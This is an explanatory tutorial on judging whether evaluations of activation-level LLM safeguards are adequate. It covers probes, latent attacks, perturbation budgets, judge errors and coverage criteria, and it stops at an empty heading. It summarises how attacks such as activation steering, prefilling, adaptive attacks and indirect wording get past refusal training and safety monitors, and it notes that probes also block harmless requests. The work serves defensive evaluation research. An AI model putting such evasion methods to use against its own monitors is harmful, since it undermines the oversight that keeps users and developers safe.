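# How to judge whether a latent-space safety evaluation is adequate

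## Activation-level defenses and the idea of an adequate test

A latent-space safety evaluation tests safeguards that work on the numbers a large language model computes internally, rather than on the text going in or coming out, as more familiar filters do. Developers use these safeguards against misuse, for example to stop a model from helping with a cyberattack. The evaluator attacks the safeguard in as many ways as time allows and counts the failures. Finding no failures is much harder to interpret than finding many, because it could mean either that the safeguard is strong or that the tests were weak. Software engineers have had the same trouble with ordinary programs for half a century, and they call the question of whether a set of tests was thorough enough *test adequacy*.

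### Activations and the defenses that use them

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes a vector for each token, often several thousand numbers long. This vector is the *activation* at that layer and token position, and the space of all such vectors is the *latent space*. A layer does not compute its vector from scratch. It takes the vector from the layer before and adds two updates: one from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a small feed-forward network that works on the current token alone. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write this for token *t* and layer *l* as

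h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + a(t, l) + m(t, l),

where *h* is the activation, *a* the attention update and *m* the feed-forward update.

A language model can be split in two at some layer. The lower part, *f*, turns a prompt *x* into activations, and the upper part, *g*, turns those activations into next-token probabilities, so the whole model is g(f(x)). An *activation-level defense* reads or changes the activations that pass from *f* to *g*. These defenses fall into three main families.

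A *probe* is a small classifier that reads activations while the model runs and outputs a score for a property such as harmfulness, so that the system can intervene when the score passes a threshold. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, averaged over the tokens. Probes add little computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has put probes for cyberattack requests into user-facing versions of its Gemini model, and that probes trained on short prompts generalized badly to long ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer probe from the company Reflection AI, which detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in held-out transcripts of AI agents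 at work. The threshold was set so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a separate set of harmless transcripts.

*Representation rerouting* retrains a model so that its activations on harmful text become orthogonal to the original ones, while its activations on ordinary text stay close to the originals. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, hoping that the changed activations would prevent the model from finishing a harmful answer, whatever the prompt.

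*Latent adversarial training* searches for a small change to the activations that pushes the model toward a harmful answer, then fine-tunes the model to answer safely with that change in place. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply such changes at several layers at once. The search step is a *latent attack*, and an evaluator may well use the same algorithm to test the finished model. A good result could then mean only that the model has learned to withstand that algorithm. Which tokens a defense covers also matters. Working on language models that classify text, He and colleagues tried a defense that corrected activations only at the last token. Attacks spread over several tokens got past it because the attention blocks in later layers carried the uncorrected changes forward to the final position.

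### When the attack finds nothing

Suppose an evaluator attacks a defended model for a week and gets no harmful output. This result alone does not show whether the defense is sound or the attack was too weak to find the failures that exist.

Research on image classifiers gives some idea of how often a defense looks robust only because the attack used to test it was weak. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) re-examined the evaluations of thirteen published defenses against small, malicious changes to an image. They altered each defended classifier just enough to guarantee that a successful attack existed, then ran the original evaluation's attack on the altered version. Eleven of the thirteen evaluations failed this check. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann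 and colleagues broke the remaining two. The sample is small and the results may not carry over to language models, but most of these peer-reviewed evaluations could not have supported their conclusions.

In language models too, though on a smaller scale, a weak attack can make a defense look better than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues ran several attacks on a version of Llama-3 8B that they had hardened with latent adversarial training. AutoPrompt, which searches for a string of tokens to add to the prompt, had a success rate of zero to three decimal places. A method in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt succeeded 3.3% of the time, and prefilling, where the attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer, succeeded 6.8% of the time. An evaluator who used only AutoPrompt would have reported a perfect defense. Sheshadri and colleagues suspected that their automatic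 grader counted many failed attacks as successes, but they also found, by hand, prompts that got around the model's training, so the weakness was real.

Standard benchmarks also have this problem. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined which unsafe patterns of tool use remain after AI agents that use external tools pass safety tests, and found significant gaps in the tests.

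### Adequacy in software testing

A *test suite* for an ordinary program is a set of inputs. For an activation-level defense, it consists of the prompts, activation changes and attack algorithms that the evaluation runs, along with the algorithms' settings. An *oracle* is whatever decides whether a test passed, such as a human rater, a classifier or another language model. An *adequacy criterion* is a rule for deciding when a test suite is thorough enough for a stated purpose.

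A very small program shows why the rule matters. Its specification is to block every response with a harm score of 0.8 or more and release the rest.

```
def check(score):
    action = "release"
    if score > 0.8:
        action = "block"
    return action
```

The third line is wrong. It should read `>=`, since the specification includes 0.8 itself.

| Score | Required action | What the program returns |
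|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | release | release |
| 0.9 | block | block |
| 0.8 | block | release |

A test suite with the scores 0.2 and 0.9 exercises every line, branch and path in the program. The 0.9 alone runs all five lines, and the 0.2 takes the other branch of the `if`. *Coverage* is the share of such elements that a suite exercises, so this suite has 100% line, branch and path coverage. It still misses the fault, because the program's output is correct for both scores. Adding 0.8 to the suite would catch the fault without changing the coverage.

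One way to discover that the smaller suite was too weak is to change the program on purpose. The tester makes a copy with a single alteration, called a *mutant*, and runs both versions on the same inputs. Suppose the alteration turns `>` into `>=`. Both versions return the same answers on 0.2 and 0.9, so the mutant survives, which shows that no input in the suite distinguishes "more than 0.8" from "0.8 or more". Only the score 0.8 does. Once the tester adds it, the outputs differ, which kills the mutant, and the tester has to look up what the specification requires at 0.8. In this case the mutant happens to be the correct program, but the tester did not need to know that. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* treats coverage similarly, more as a source of hints about missing tests than as proof that testing is finished.

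The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but never show that none are left. Goodenough and Gerhart replied in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) with a theorem that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. The theorem depends on two properties of the criterion used to select the tests. A criterion is *reliable* if a program that passes one test suite satisfying it passes every such suite. It is *valid* if, for every error in the program, some suite that satisfies the criterion can reveal it. When both hold, passing a single suite is enough to show that the program has no errors.

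For the five-line program, "run every line" is valid, because a suite with 0.8 and 0.9 runs every line and exposes the fault. It is not reliable, because a suite with 0.9 alone also runs every line but passes. Goodenough and Gerhart warned that exercising all statements or all paths is usually not enough for reliability. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) summarizes a result that soon followed, that no computable criterion is both valid and reliable in general. For any given program, though, a criterion always has at least one of the two properties. If none of a criterion's suites can reveal the fault, its results are consistent and it counts as reliable, so a test method can pass consistently even when it cannot reveal the fault.

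Researchers then turned from ideal criteria to usable approximations. Zhu and colleagues define an adequacy criterion as a function C(p, s, t) of a program *p*, a specification *s* and a test set *t*. One form returns true or false and is used to decide when to stop testing; another returns a degree of adequacy between 0 and 1. This definition is useful because it makes adequacy depend on the program and the specification as well as the test set. For an activation-level defense, *p* is the defended model, *s* is the safety claim and *t* is everything the evaluation runs. A test set that is good enough for the claim "the probe flags plain requests for malware" may be hopelessly inadequate for the claim "no attacker can get malware past the probe".

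In 1986, Elaine Weyuker proposed a list of axioms that a test adequacy criterion should satisfy. Every program should have some adequate test set, and for at least one program that set should be smaller than the set of all possible inputs. Adding tests to an adequate set should never make it inadequate, and the empty set should never be adequate. Critics pointed out that most known criteria meet these mild demands, so the axioms do little to help anyone choose a criterion. Her negative axioms are more useful to an evaluator. Two programs with very similar text or behavior may still need different tests. Tests that are adequate for a program's parts may be inadequate for the whole, and vice versa.

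Both warnings apply to activation-level defenses. A test suite that is adequate for one model may not be adequate for a fine-tuned version of it. Kramár and colleagues describe a cascade in which a probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Testing the probe and the language model separately would not test the handover between them.

Zhu and colleagues see a clear link between adequacy criteria and the ability to find faults, but they write that the exact relationship between any particular criterion and the correctness of the software remains unclear.

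### Where the analogy with software is doubtful

The function C needs a specification, and nobody has a full one for a language model. *Harmful* has no definition as crisp as "0.8 or more". *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) proposes describing the test data explicitly to substitute for the missing requirements, and notes that the common practice is instead to split one pool of data into training and test sets. Developers' own safety documents could also serve as a specification. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) extracted 56 safety claims from the published system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Prompts could test only 29 of them, and the benchmark prompts they selected tested 17 of those 29. Some claims are also hard to contradict. One is that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse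 attempts even without extensive jailbreaks, so a harmful answer is no evidence against it.

The program *p* also causes difficulty. Ordinary software has explicit branches, and different inputs take different routes through them. A neural network performs more or less the same arithmetic on every prompt, so a single prompt would score close to 100% on line coverage. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* that the network's decisions lie in its learned parameters. Researchers have therefore invented other coverage measures. Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) combine several in *ADEPT*, including measures based on active neurons, learned features of the input and boundaries between the model's decisions. Whether any of these measures tracks real faults is an empirical question. For mutants, the tester must also choose whether to plant the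 defect in the training process or directly in the trained model. Liem (2021) argues in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* that current methods blur the line between the code under test and the test code, and doubts that the planted defects are realistic.

Chance also affects how much a single failure shows. The five-line program gives the same answer to 0.8 every time, so one wrong answer proves a fault. A language model usually samples its output, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Probes are designed to allow some errors. The one from Alfano and colleagues missed about 7% of harmful passages at its chosen threshold, which its developers rightly reported as a good result. A single miss therefore refutes very little. The claim under test has to be about a rate, and the evidence for it has to include a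 sample size.

The oracle is also less reliable, because deciding whether a long answer gives an attacker real help takes a lot of judgment, unlike checking whether a program returned "block". Moshood and colleagues rewrote their benchmark prompts in 1,836 ways, and automated classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model that had refused the original request seemed to comply with the new version. Human reviewers confirmed 19 of them. These false positives make a model look worse than it is, but a patient reviewer can remove them. The opposite error is more dangerous when a test reports no failures, because reviewers never see a harmful answer that the classifier marked as harmless.

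The largest difference between testing software and evaluating a defense is that a defense faces an attacker. Software testers can account for chance by drawing inputs at random from the distribution that users will produce and estimating how often the program fails. That works as long as nobody is looking for the failures, but an attacker who finds one prompt that works has reason to keep repeating it. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore compare evaluating a defense to proving impossibility, since the evaluation has to consider all possible adversaries and show that none can succeed.

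Probes are also vulnerable to *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks. By contrast, Alfano and colleagues report that in a replay of attacks that the security company Gray Swan had made on their model, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% once they counted every attack that the probe flagged as blocked. But the attacks in a replay are fixed, so the drop only measures how well the probe handles attackers who had no chance to react to it.

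## Stating the claim that the evaluation must support

A test suite is adequate only for a particular claim, so an evaluator should write down the claim before choosing tests. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends this order. For example, a developer might start with a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model, turn it into a requirement that the safeguards prevent this, and then specify the attackers it is considering and its assumptions about them.

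Evaluators can take claims from developers' own documents, but many of those claims are hard to test. Moshood and colleagues examined 56 system-card claims and could not test 27 of them with prompts. Of those 27, 18 concerned internal behavior or an evaluation that outsiders could not repeat, and six concerned one component, such as a guardrail, apart from the rest of the system. Evaluators who can read activations may be able to test a component directly. The researchers judged that a model refusing a request but complying with a reworded version would count against only 11 of the other 29 claims. Benchmark prompts covered nine of those 11, and rewording the prompts produced counterexamples to six. The researchers reported the other three as having no observed counterexample, separately from the two that no prompt covered.

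In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) break a claim about attacks into a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful goals and the conditions under which the attacker works. They add a rule for combining many attempts into one success rate. For an activation-level defense, the evaluator must also specify where in the model the attacker may make changes, how large those changes may be, and how many false alarms or how much lost usefulness the defense may cause.

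### What the attacker may change, and where

Claims about probes usually assume an attacker who can change only the input text, like someone using a chatbot. This is because someone who has downloaded the model can also change its activations and weights, and can delete the probe.

If real attackers can only type prompts, a latent attack is an imperfect stand-in for prompts that nobody has thought of yet. It may find a failure that no user could cause, because no prompt produces the activation involved. A prompt can also move activations further than a small perturbation budget allows. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote each of 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same intent. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, refused the direct version of 284 requests but answered the indirect version. On those requests,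 the indirect wording alone lowered the model's internal reading of harm by 2.4 standard deviations. A model that withstands a bounded latent attack may therefore still fail against ordinary text.

The evaluator should also state what the attacker knows and what resources the attacker has. A query limit is a poor measure of those resources, because some attacks use far more computation per query than others. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured computation instead, and found that the amount needed for a successful attack varied by up to about five times across categories of harm within a single model.

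For a latent attack, the claim also needs to list the layers and token positions where the attacker may alter activations. An attacker who may alter them at every token of a long answer has many more chances to steer the model away from its intended behavior than one who may alter them at a single token.

### The perturbation budget

A *norm* expresses the size of a change as one number. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the L∞ norm is the largest entry, ignoring sign. Capping one norm allows different attacks from capping the other. If each activation has 4,096 entries, a cap of 0.1 on every entry allows an L2 norm of up to 0.1 × √4096 = 6.4. An L2 cap of 6.4 would let the attacker change a single entry by 6.4.

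A fixed budget also allows a different relative change at different depths, because each layer adds its updates to the activation. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple model of this growth, in which *n* perpendicular updates of size *c* have a sum of size *c*√*n*. That is 2.8*c* after 8 updates and 11.3*c* after 128, so a change that is 10% of the activation's size after 8 updates is only 2.5% after 128. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes growth that can be exponential. Beam divides by √*n* to keep the size roughly constant, so a budget copied from a more common design would be wrong for it.

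The usual remedy is to make the budget a fraction of the typical norm at each layer:

‖δ(t, l)‖ ≤ ε · N(l),

where δ(t, l) is the change at token *t* and layer *l*, N(l) is the median activation norm at that layer on ordinary text, and ε is the allowed fraction. One typical norm per layer is reasonable, since *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that norms vary little within a layer. The same work notes that a few entries can be enormous and yet stay almost the same on every input. Suppose they supply 99% of the squared norm. All the other entries together then have a tenth of the total norm, and a 10% budget is large enough to wipe them out. An evaluator can avoid this by leaving the enormous entries out when computing N(l).

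### Failures and false alarms

What counts as a failure depends partly on the number of attempts allowed. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues give this example because a published comparison had allowed one attack 392 tries per request and another only one. They also found that a "harmful" test set included requests for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without failing in any sense that matters.

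*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) states its claim more explicitly than most papers. It tests a system from Anthropic that combines probes with separate classifiers, and claims that in over 1,700 hours of attacks nobody got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. The paper grades detail with a written rubric. The claim explicitly leaves open the possibility that an attack got such answers to seven of the eight questions.

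A probe that flags everything catches every attack, so the claim needs a limit on false alarms and a named set of harmless text on which to measure them. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting false-positive rates on benign prompts. Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, while Alfano and colleagues allowed their probe to flag up to 5% of a set of deliberately difficult harmless transcripts. Because these rates apply to different kinds of text, the hundredfold gap is weak evidence of which defense is more precise. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found that probes blocked most harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones, even though they had blocked few harmless requests on another benchmark. For a model trained to refuse, the problems that correspond to false alarms are needless refusals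 and lost ability.

### Two claims written out

Here is a complete claim for a probe against cyberattacks. The numbers in both examples are invented.

> The attacker can send up to 50,000 tokens of text per attempt, knows that a probe exists but never sees its scores, and has 500 attempts at each goal. The probe reads layer 30 at every token and flags a conversation if any score passes the threshold. It flags at most 1% of ordinary conversations and at most 5% of harmless security work. For at least 90% of 200 listed goals, it flags every attempt that gets real help with a cyberattack. Two security specialists, who do not see the scores, decide what counts as real help.

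A vague version of the claim would be "the probe detects harmful requests accurately", and Karne's results show how easily a weak suite could support it. A linear probe in that study, with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless conversations, caught 94% of the blunt requests, but Gemma answered only 12 of those 647 requests. When the wording was indirect, Gemma answered 340, and the probe caught 21% of those, compared with 67% of the ones Gemma refused. The probe still did well on a common summary score for the indirect requests, ranking a harmful request above a harmless one 91% of the time. The full claim counts only the cases where the model actually helps, so a suite of blunt requests could not support it.

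For a model trained to refuse, the claim might be:

> The attacker knows the weights but may change only activations, by adding vectors at any layer or layers, at every token of the request and the answer. At each position, the vector's L2 norm is at most 10% of that layer's median activation norm on ordinary text. The attacker may take 1,000 gradient steps per request and sample ten answers. At most 2% of 300 listed harmful requests get coherent, substantial help in even one of the ten answers, as judged by two human raters. With no attack, the model refuses at most 2% of a named set of harmless requests on similar topics and scores within one point of the original model on a general knowledge test.

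The claim "the model keeps refusing when its activations are perturbed" is vague. Adding one small random vector at one layer would be enough to test it, and most models would probably pass.

### How layer and direction change the verdict

*Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, ACL 2026) shows how much depends on these choices. Its *activation steering attack* (ASA) adds a vector at one layer while the model answers a harmful request. The researchers tried the attack with 100 requests at every layer of 12 open models, 43,200 cases in all. One version draws the vector at random, and the other computes it from a gradient, which measures how much a small change in each entry of the activation would change the probability of a harmful opening line.

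Gu and colleagues rescale every vector so that its entries have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the activation's entries. The rescaled vector and the activation then have the same squared L2 norm, d(μ² + σ²) for *d* entries, so the perturbation's norm is 100% of the activation's. When μ is small, adding a random vector of that size turns the activation by about 45 degrees. Gu and colleagues call such perturbations minor, but they are ten times larger than the refusal claim above allows, so a model could satisfy that claim and still fail this test.

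To see the effect without relying on a judge, they measure how unlikely the model's original response *y* to the request *x* has become:

L(x, y) = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎),

where π is the probability that the altered model gives to each token after the ones before it. If the original response was a refusal, a rising value means that the model is moving away from it. This gives a graded signal even while the answers stay safe. It cannot separate harm from gibberish, though, since both make the refusal less likely.

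The success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave unsafe answers to 18% of the requests with no attack at all, were as follows.

| Vector | Success at the worst single layer | Success at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random, seed 42 | 42% | 92% |
| Random, seed 45 | 56% | 98% |
| Random, seed 48 | 65% | 96% |
| Gradient | 82% | 99% |

In the last column, the gradient attack does hardly better than noise, which suggests that the model is generally fragile at this budget. At the worst single layer, however, the attack clearly beats all three random vectors, which suggests a directed weakness. Changing only the random seed moved the result by 23 percentage points. Gu and colleagues respond by fixing the seed at 42 in their main experiments, which makes the results repeatable, but that seed also gives the lowest figure for this model. Reporting the spread over several seeds would be better.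 The attack also grew stronger as the answers became longer and the number of altered tokens increased.

The weakest layer also changed, from layer 25 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to layer 17 in the Instruct version. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, it changed from layer 14 to layer 19 after the researchers trained the model to withstand these perturbations. Some of this may be noise, since each layer was tested on 100 requests and the seed affects the results. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) found that training against attacks at layers 8 to 16 of Qwen3-8B lowered attack success the most, so the middle layers are a sensible place to start. But an evaluator who attacks only the layer that was weakest in an earlier model may miss the weakest layer in the new one.

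Gu and colleagues also collected 4,862 successful attacks into a benchmark, ASABench, using 60% for training and 40% for testing. Each entry records the request, the attacked layer, and the answers before and after the attack. A defended model that does well on the test portion has learned to resist this attack at layers where the attack used to work, which is much narrower than resisting latent attacks in general.

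### Errors in the oracle

Both example claims rely on human raters, who are slow and expensive. Most evaluations use an automated judge instead, and its mistakes can decide the result. If α is the true attack success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will on average be

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each model.

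A judge that misses harm can make a weak defense look perfect. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 model responses. Three small chat models, prompted to act as judges, caught 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful responses. Suppose an evaluation draws out five harmful responses. If the judge's errors are independent, the judge that catches 17% will miss all five about 40% of the time, and the evaluator will report no failures. Gao did not tune the prompts, and larger models may well do better, but an evaluator would need to check that.

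Automated judges also flag harmless responses as harmful. In the same test, a classifier built for this task caught 97% of the harmful responses but also flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful during attacks, and human raters judged only 22% of them harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance on average. Because one judge had already flagged all of these answers, they are probably harder to classify than a typical batch.

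False alarms accumulate when an evaluation counts a request as a success if any one layer produces a success. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, then across 32 layers 81% of requests would show at least one "success" even if the model never failed. Gu and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels on only 79% of a sample of 100 answers, so some of the very high rates in the last column of the table may come from the judge.

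Incoherent text needs its own scoring rule. When Gu and colleagues left out the rescaling step, Llama models produced strings of repeated fragments. Gu and colleagues told their judge to count harmless nonsense as safe. That is sensible for a claim about harm, but a defense that answers ordinary users with nonsense still fails them. Representation rerouting can produce such text by design, and Schwinn and colleagues warn, though they did not test it, that this may confuse judges further.

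Schwinn and colleagues had people check only flagged answers, because most unflagged answers are plain refusals and reading them is tedious. An evaluator who wants to report zero failures still has to read a random sample of the unflagged answers.

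## Measuring what a test suite covers

Once the claim is written down, an evaluator can ask how much of the model's behavior the tests exercise. One suite of 500 harmful prompts might span forty kinds of harm, while another rewords a single request for malware 500 times. If neither produces a failure, the first suite gives stronger evidence of safety. Coverage measures quantify this difference in breadth. For neural networks, they use only the model's activations, so they need no oracle but also can't show whether the model failed any of the tests.

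Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, give a general recipe. The tester divides the network into units, chooses a rule φ that scores each unit *u* from its values on the test suite *T*, and averages the scores:

coverage(T) = (1 / number of units) · Σ φ(u, T).

The measures differ in what they take as a unit and in what it takes to cover one.

### Neuron coverage and its variants

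The first of them was *neuron coverage* (NC), which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017 with DeepXplore, a tool for testing image classifiers and other networks. A *neuron* here is one entry of a layer's output. A test suite covers neuron *n* if the neuron's value aₙ(x) exceeds a threshold θ on at least one input *x*:

NC(T) = (number of neurons with aₙ(x) > θ for some x in T) / (number of neurons).

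Neuron coverage is the counterpart of line coverage and is about as easy to satisfy. Ren and colleagues found that 5,000 ordinary test inputs covered every neuron of BERT, a small language model from 2018, when the activation threshold θ was 0.25, so no further test could have raised the score. With θ at 0.75, the same inputs covered 83% of the neurons.

*K-multisection neuron coverage* (KMNC) demands more. The tester records each neuron's lowest and highest value on the training data and divides that range into *k* equal sections. Then

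KMNC(T) = (number of sections that some x in T reaches) / (k × number of neurons).

If a neuron ranges from 0 to 10 and *k* is 5, tests that give it values of 1, 3 and 3.5 reach two of its five sections. Two related measures count the neurons that some test pushes outside the training range. *Neuron boundary coverage* (NBC) counts both ends of the range, and *strong neuron activation coverage* (SNAC) counts only the upper end. All three measures need a pass over the training data. In *Investigating Coverage Criteria in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) ruled this out as too slow for large models. Ren and colleagues could compute the measures because they had fine-tuned their models on known datasets.

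In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed *neural coverage* (NLC), which avoids thresholds altogether. It measures how widely the neurons' values spread and how they vary together. For layer *l* with mₗ neurons,

NLC(l) = (1 / mₗ²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(aᵢ, aⱼ)|,

where the covariance cov(aᵢ, aⱼ) is the average product of the two neurons' deviations from their means. The score for the whole network is the sum over its layers.

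Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that the NLC score can fall when the tester adds tests, a flaw that the cruder measures avoid. If two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, its variance is 100. Adding two tests that give it +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite still contains the first two. A stopping rule based on NLC could therefore break one of Weyuker's axioms, that adding tests to an adequate set should never make it inadequate.

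Yuan and colleagues' remedy was to ignore any test that does not raise the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Suppose four tests produce the values +5, −5, +10 and −10. In that order, all four count and the variance is 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, the other two are ignored and the variance is 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. In their experiments, the last layer supplied over 89% of the total score, so they recommend reporting each layer separately. NLC also has no maximum, so testers have no target score.

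Measuring coverage is more complicated for language models than for image classifiers because every neuron has a value at every token. Ren and colleagues average over the tokens, while Zhou and colleagues mainly read the last token of the prompt. Averaging can hide brief spikes that matter to a defense. A neuron that jumps to 10 at one token out of 100 and stays at zero elsewhere averages 0.1, below any of the thresholds above. If a probe raises an alarm when any single token scores too high, the evaluator should count coverage token by token.

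### Coverage of safety concepts

Most of what a neuron-level measure counts has little to do with safety. A recipe and a poem activate different neurons, so adding both to a test suite raises its coverage without testing the defense. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria, with which they aim to count only what is relevant to safety.

1. Choose about 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the kinds of harm to be tested. This is the *calibration set*. Record the activation h(x) of each prompt at a middle layer.
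2. Subtract the average activation μ and apply principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations differ most. Keep the first 64 directions, v₁ to v₆₄, and treat each as a *concept*.
3. For every test prompt *x*, compute its *concept activation* on each direction: fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ).
4. Score the suite with six criteria, repeat for layers 15 to 18 of a 32-layer model, and average the results over the layers.

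Each criterion defines a list of elements and reports the share that at least one prompt in the suite covers.

| Criterion | Elements to cover | Prompt x covers an element if | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage (SFC) | each concept j | fⱼ(x) > θ | θ = 5 |
| Top-k feature coverage (TKFC) | each concept j | concept j is among the k strongest for x | k = 2 |
| Feature intensity coverage (FIC) | K intervals of values for each concept | fⱼ(x) falls in the interval | K = 10 |
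| Pairwise concept coverage (PCC) | each pair of concepts i, j | fᵢ(x) > θ and fⱼ(x) > θ | θ = 2.5 |
| Semantic cluster coverage (SCC) | M clusters of calibration prompts | the cluster's center is the nearest to x | M = 32 |
| Cluster boundary coverage (CBC) | the same M clusters | that center is the nearest, but more than r away | r = 8 |

In the last two criteria, each cluster is a group of calibration prompts with similar concept activations, and distances are straight-line distances between lists of 64 concept activations. Once the calibration set has fixed the directions, intervals and clusters, all six criteria have three properties that NLC lacks: adding a prompt never lowers the score, the order of the prompts doesn't affect it, and its maximum is 1.

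The method does not guarantee that each direction it calls a "concept" has a recognizable meaning. Because the calibration set contains only harmful prompts, the directions describe how harmful prompts differ from one another, and none necessarily separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Some directions do have a recognizable meaning. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, the prompts that scored highest on one later direction asked how to make a crossbow or a spear at home, and those on another concerned self-harm. The highest-scoring prompts on the first direction asked about spreading fake news and manipulating online reviews, which the benchmark labels separately.

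Principal component analysis may arbitrarily return either v or −v for the same direction. SFC as written counts only large positive values, so it misses a prompt with a large negative value that it would have counted had the software returned the opposite sign. Using the absolute value of fⱼ(x) fixes this but merges the two ends of the direction, which may correspond to quite different requests. Implementers can avoid both problems by counting the two ends as separate elements.

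### Full marks from a single prompt

A toy example with invented numbers has four concepts (fraud, weapons, hacking and harassment) and a threshold of 2 for both single concepts and pairs.

| Prompt | Fraud | Weapons | Hacking | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which mixes all four | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Four concepts make six pairs. Prompt A alone passes the threshold on every concept, so a suite containing only A scores 4/4 on SFC and 6/6 on PCC. The other four prompts together score 4/4 and 0/6. A suite of all five prompts scores 4/4 and 6/6, the same as A alone.

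Suppose the defended model refuses A, because a request for four crimes at once is blatant, but answers D, a plain request for help with hacking. The one-prompt suite misses this failure despite its maximum scores. The five-prompt suite reveals it, but neither score is higher. The formulas use only activations, so the scores would be the same whether the model answered or refused all five prompts.

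The other criteria are harder to satisfy. With *k* = 2, prompt A covers only fraud and weapons, so its TKFC is 2/4. It reaches one of the five intervals for each of the four concepts, so its FIC is 4/20. An evaluator who reported all six scores would at least notice that coverage was incomplete.

Wei and colleagues' experiments on Qwen-2.5-7B include a real case of this. The plain test suite from each of two benchmarks scored 0.99 or 1.00 on both SFC and PCC. On one of the benchmarks, adding successful jailbreaks (prompts that got past the model's safety training) raised these two scores by 0.00%. The same suite scored only 0.49 on TKFC and 0.41 on CBC. A likely reason for the high SFC and PCC scores is that the researchers used the same thresholds for every model, although activations can be larger in one model than in another. They also offer a version that sets the thresholds from the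 calibration set. It is the better default because it accounts for this difference in scale, which is also why a perturbation budget should be a fraction of the typical norm.

A test suite can also score high while leaving most of the latent space unexamined. If activations have 4,096 entries and RACC keeps 64 directions, the other 4,032 dimensions don't affect the score. Two prompts whose activations differ only along those dimensions get identical concept activations, even if a defense treats the prompts very differently.

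Coverage is almost meaningless for a latent attack. Adding a perturbation δ changes each concept activation from fⱼ(x) to fⱼ(x) + vⱼ · δ. An evaluator could set δ to θ(v₁ + v₂ + … + v₆₄). Because the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, this perturbation has an L2 norm of 8θ and raises all 64 concept activations by θ. One prompt with that perturbation would cover every concept on which the prompt already had a positive score, even if the perturbation had no effect on whether the model refuses. It makes more sense to compute coverage on the unperturbed prompts and to list the attacked layers, token positions and directions separately.

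### Testing RACC on suites of known quality

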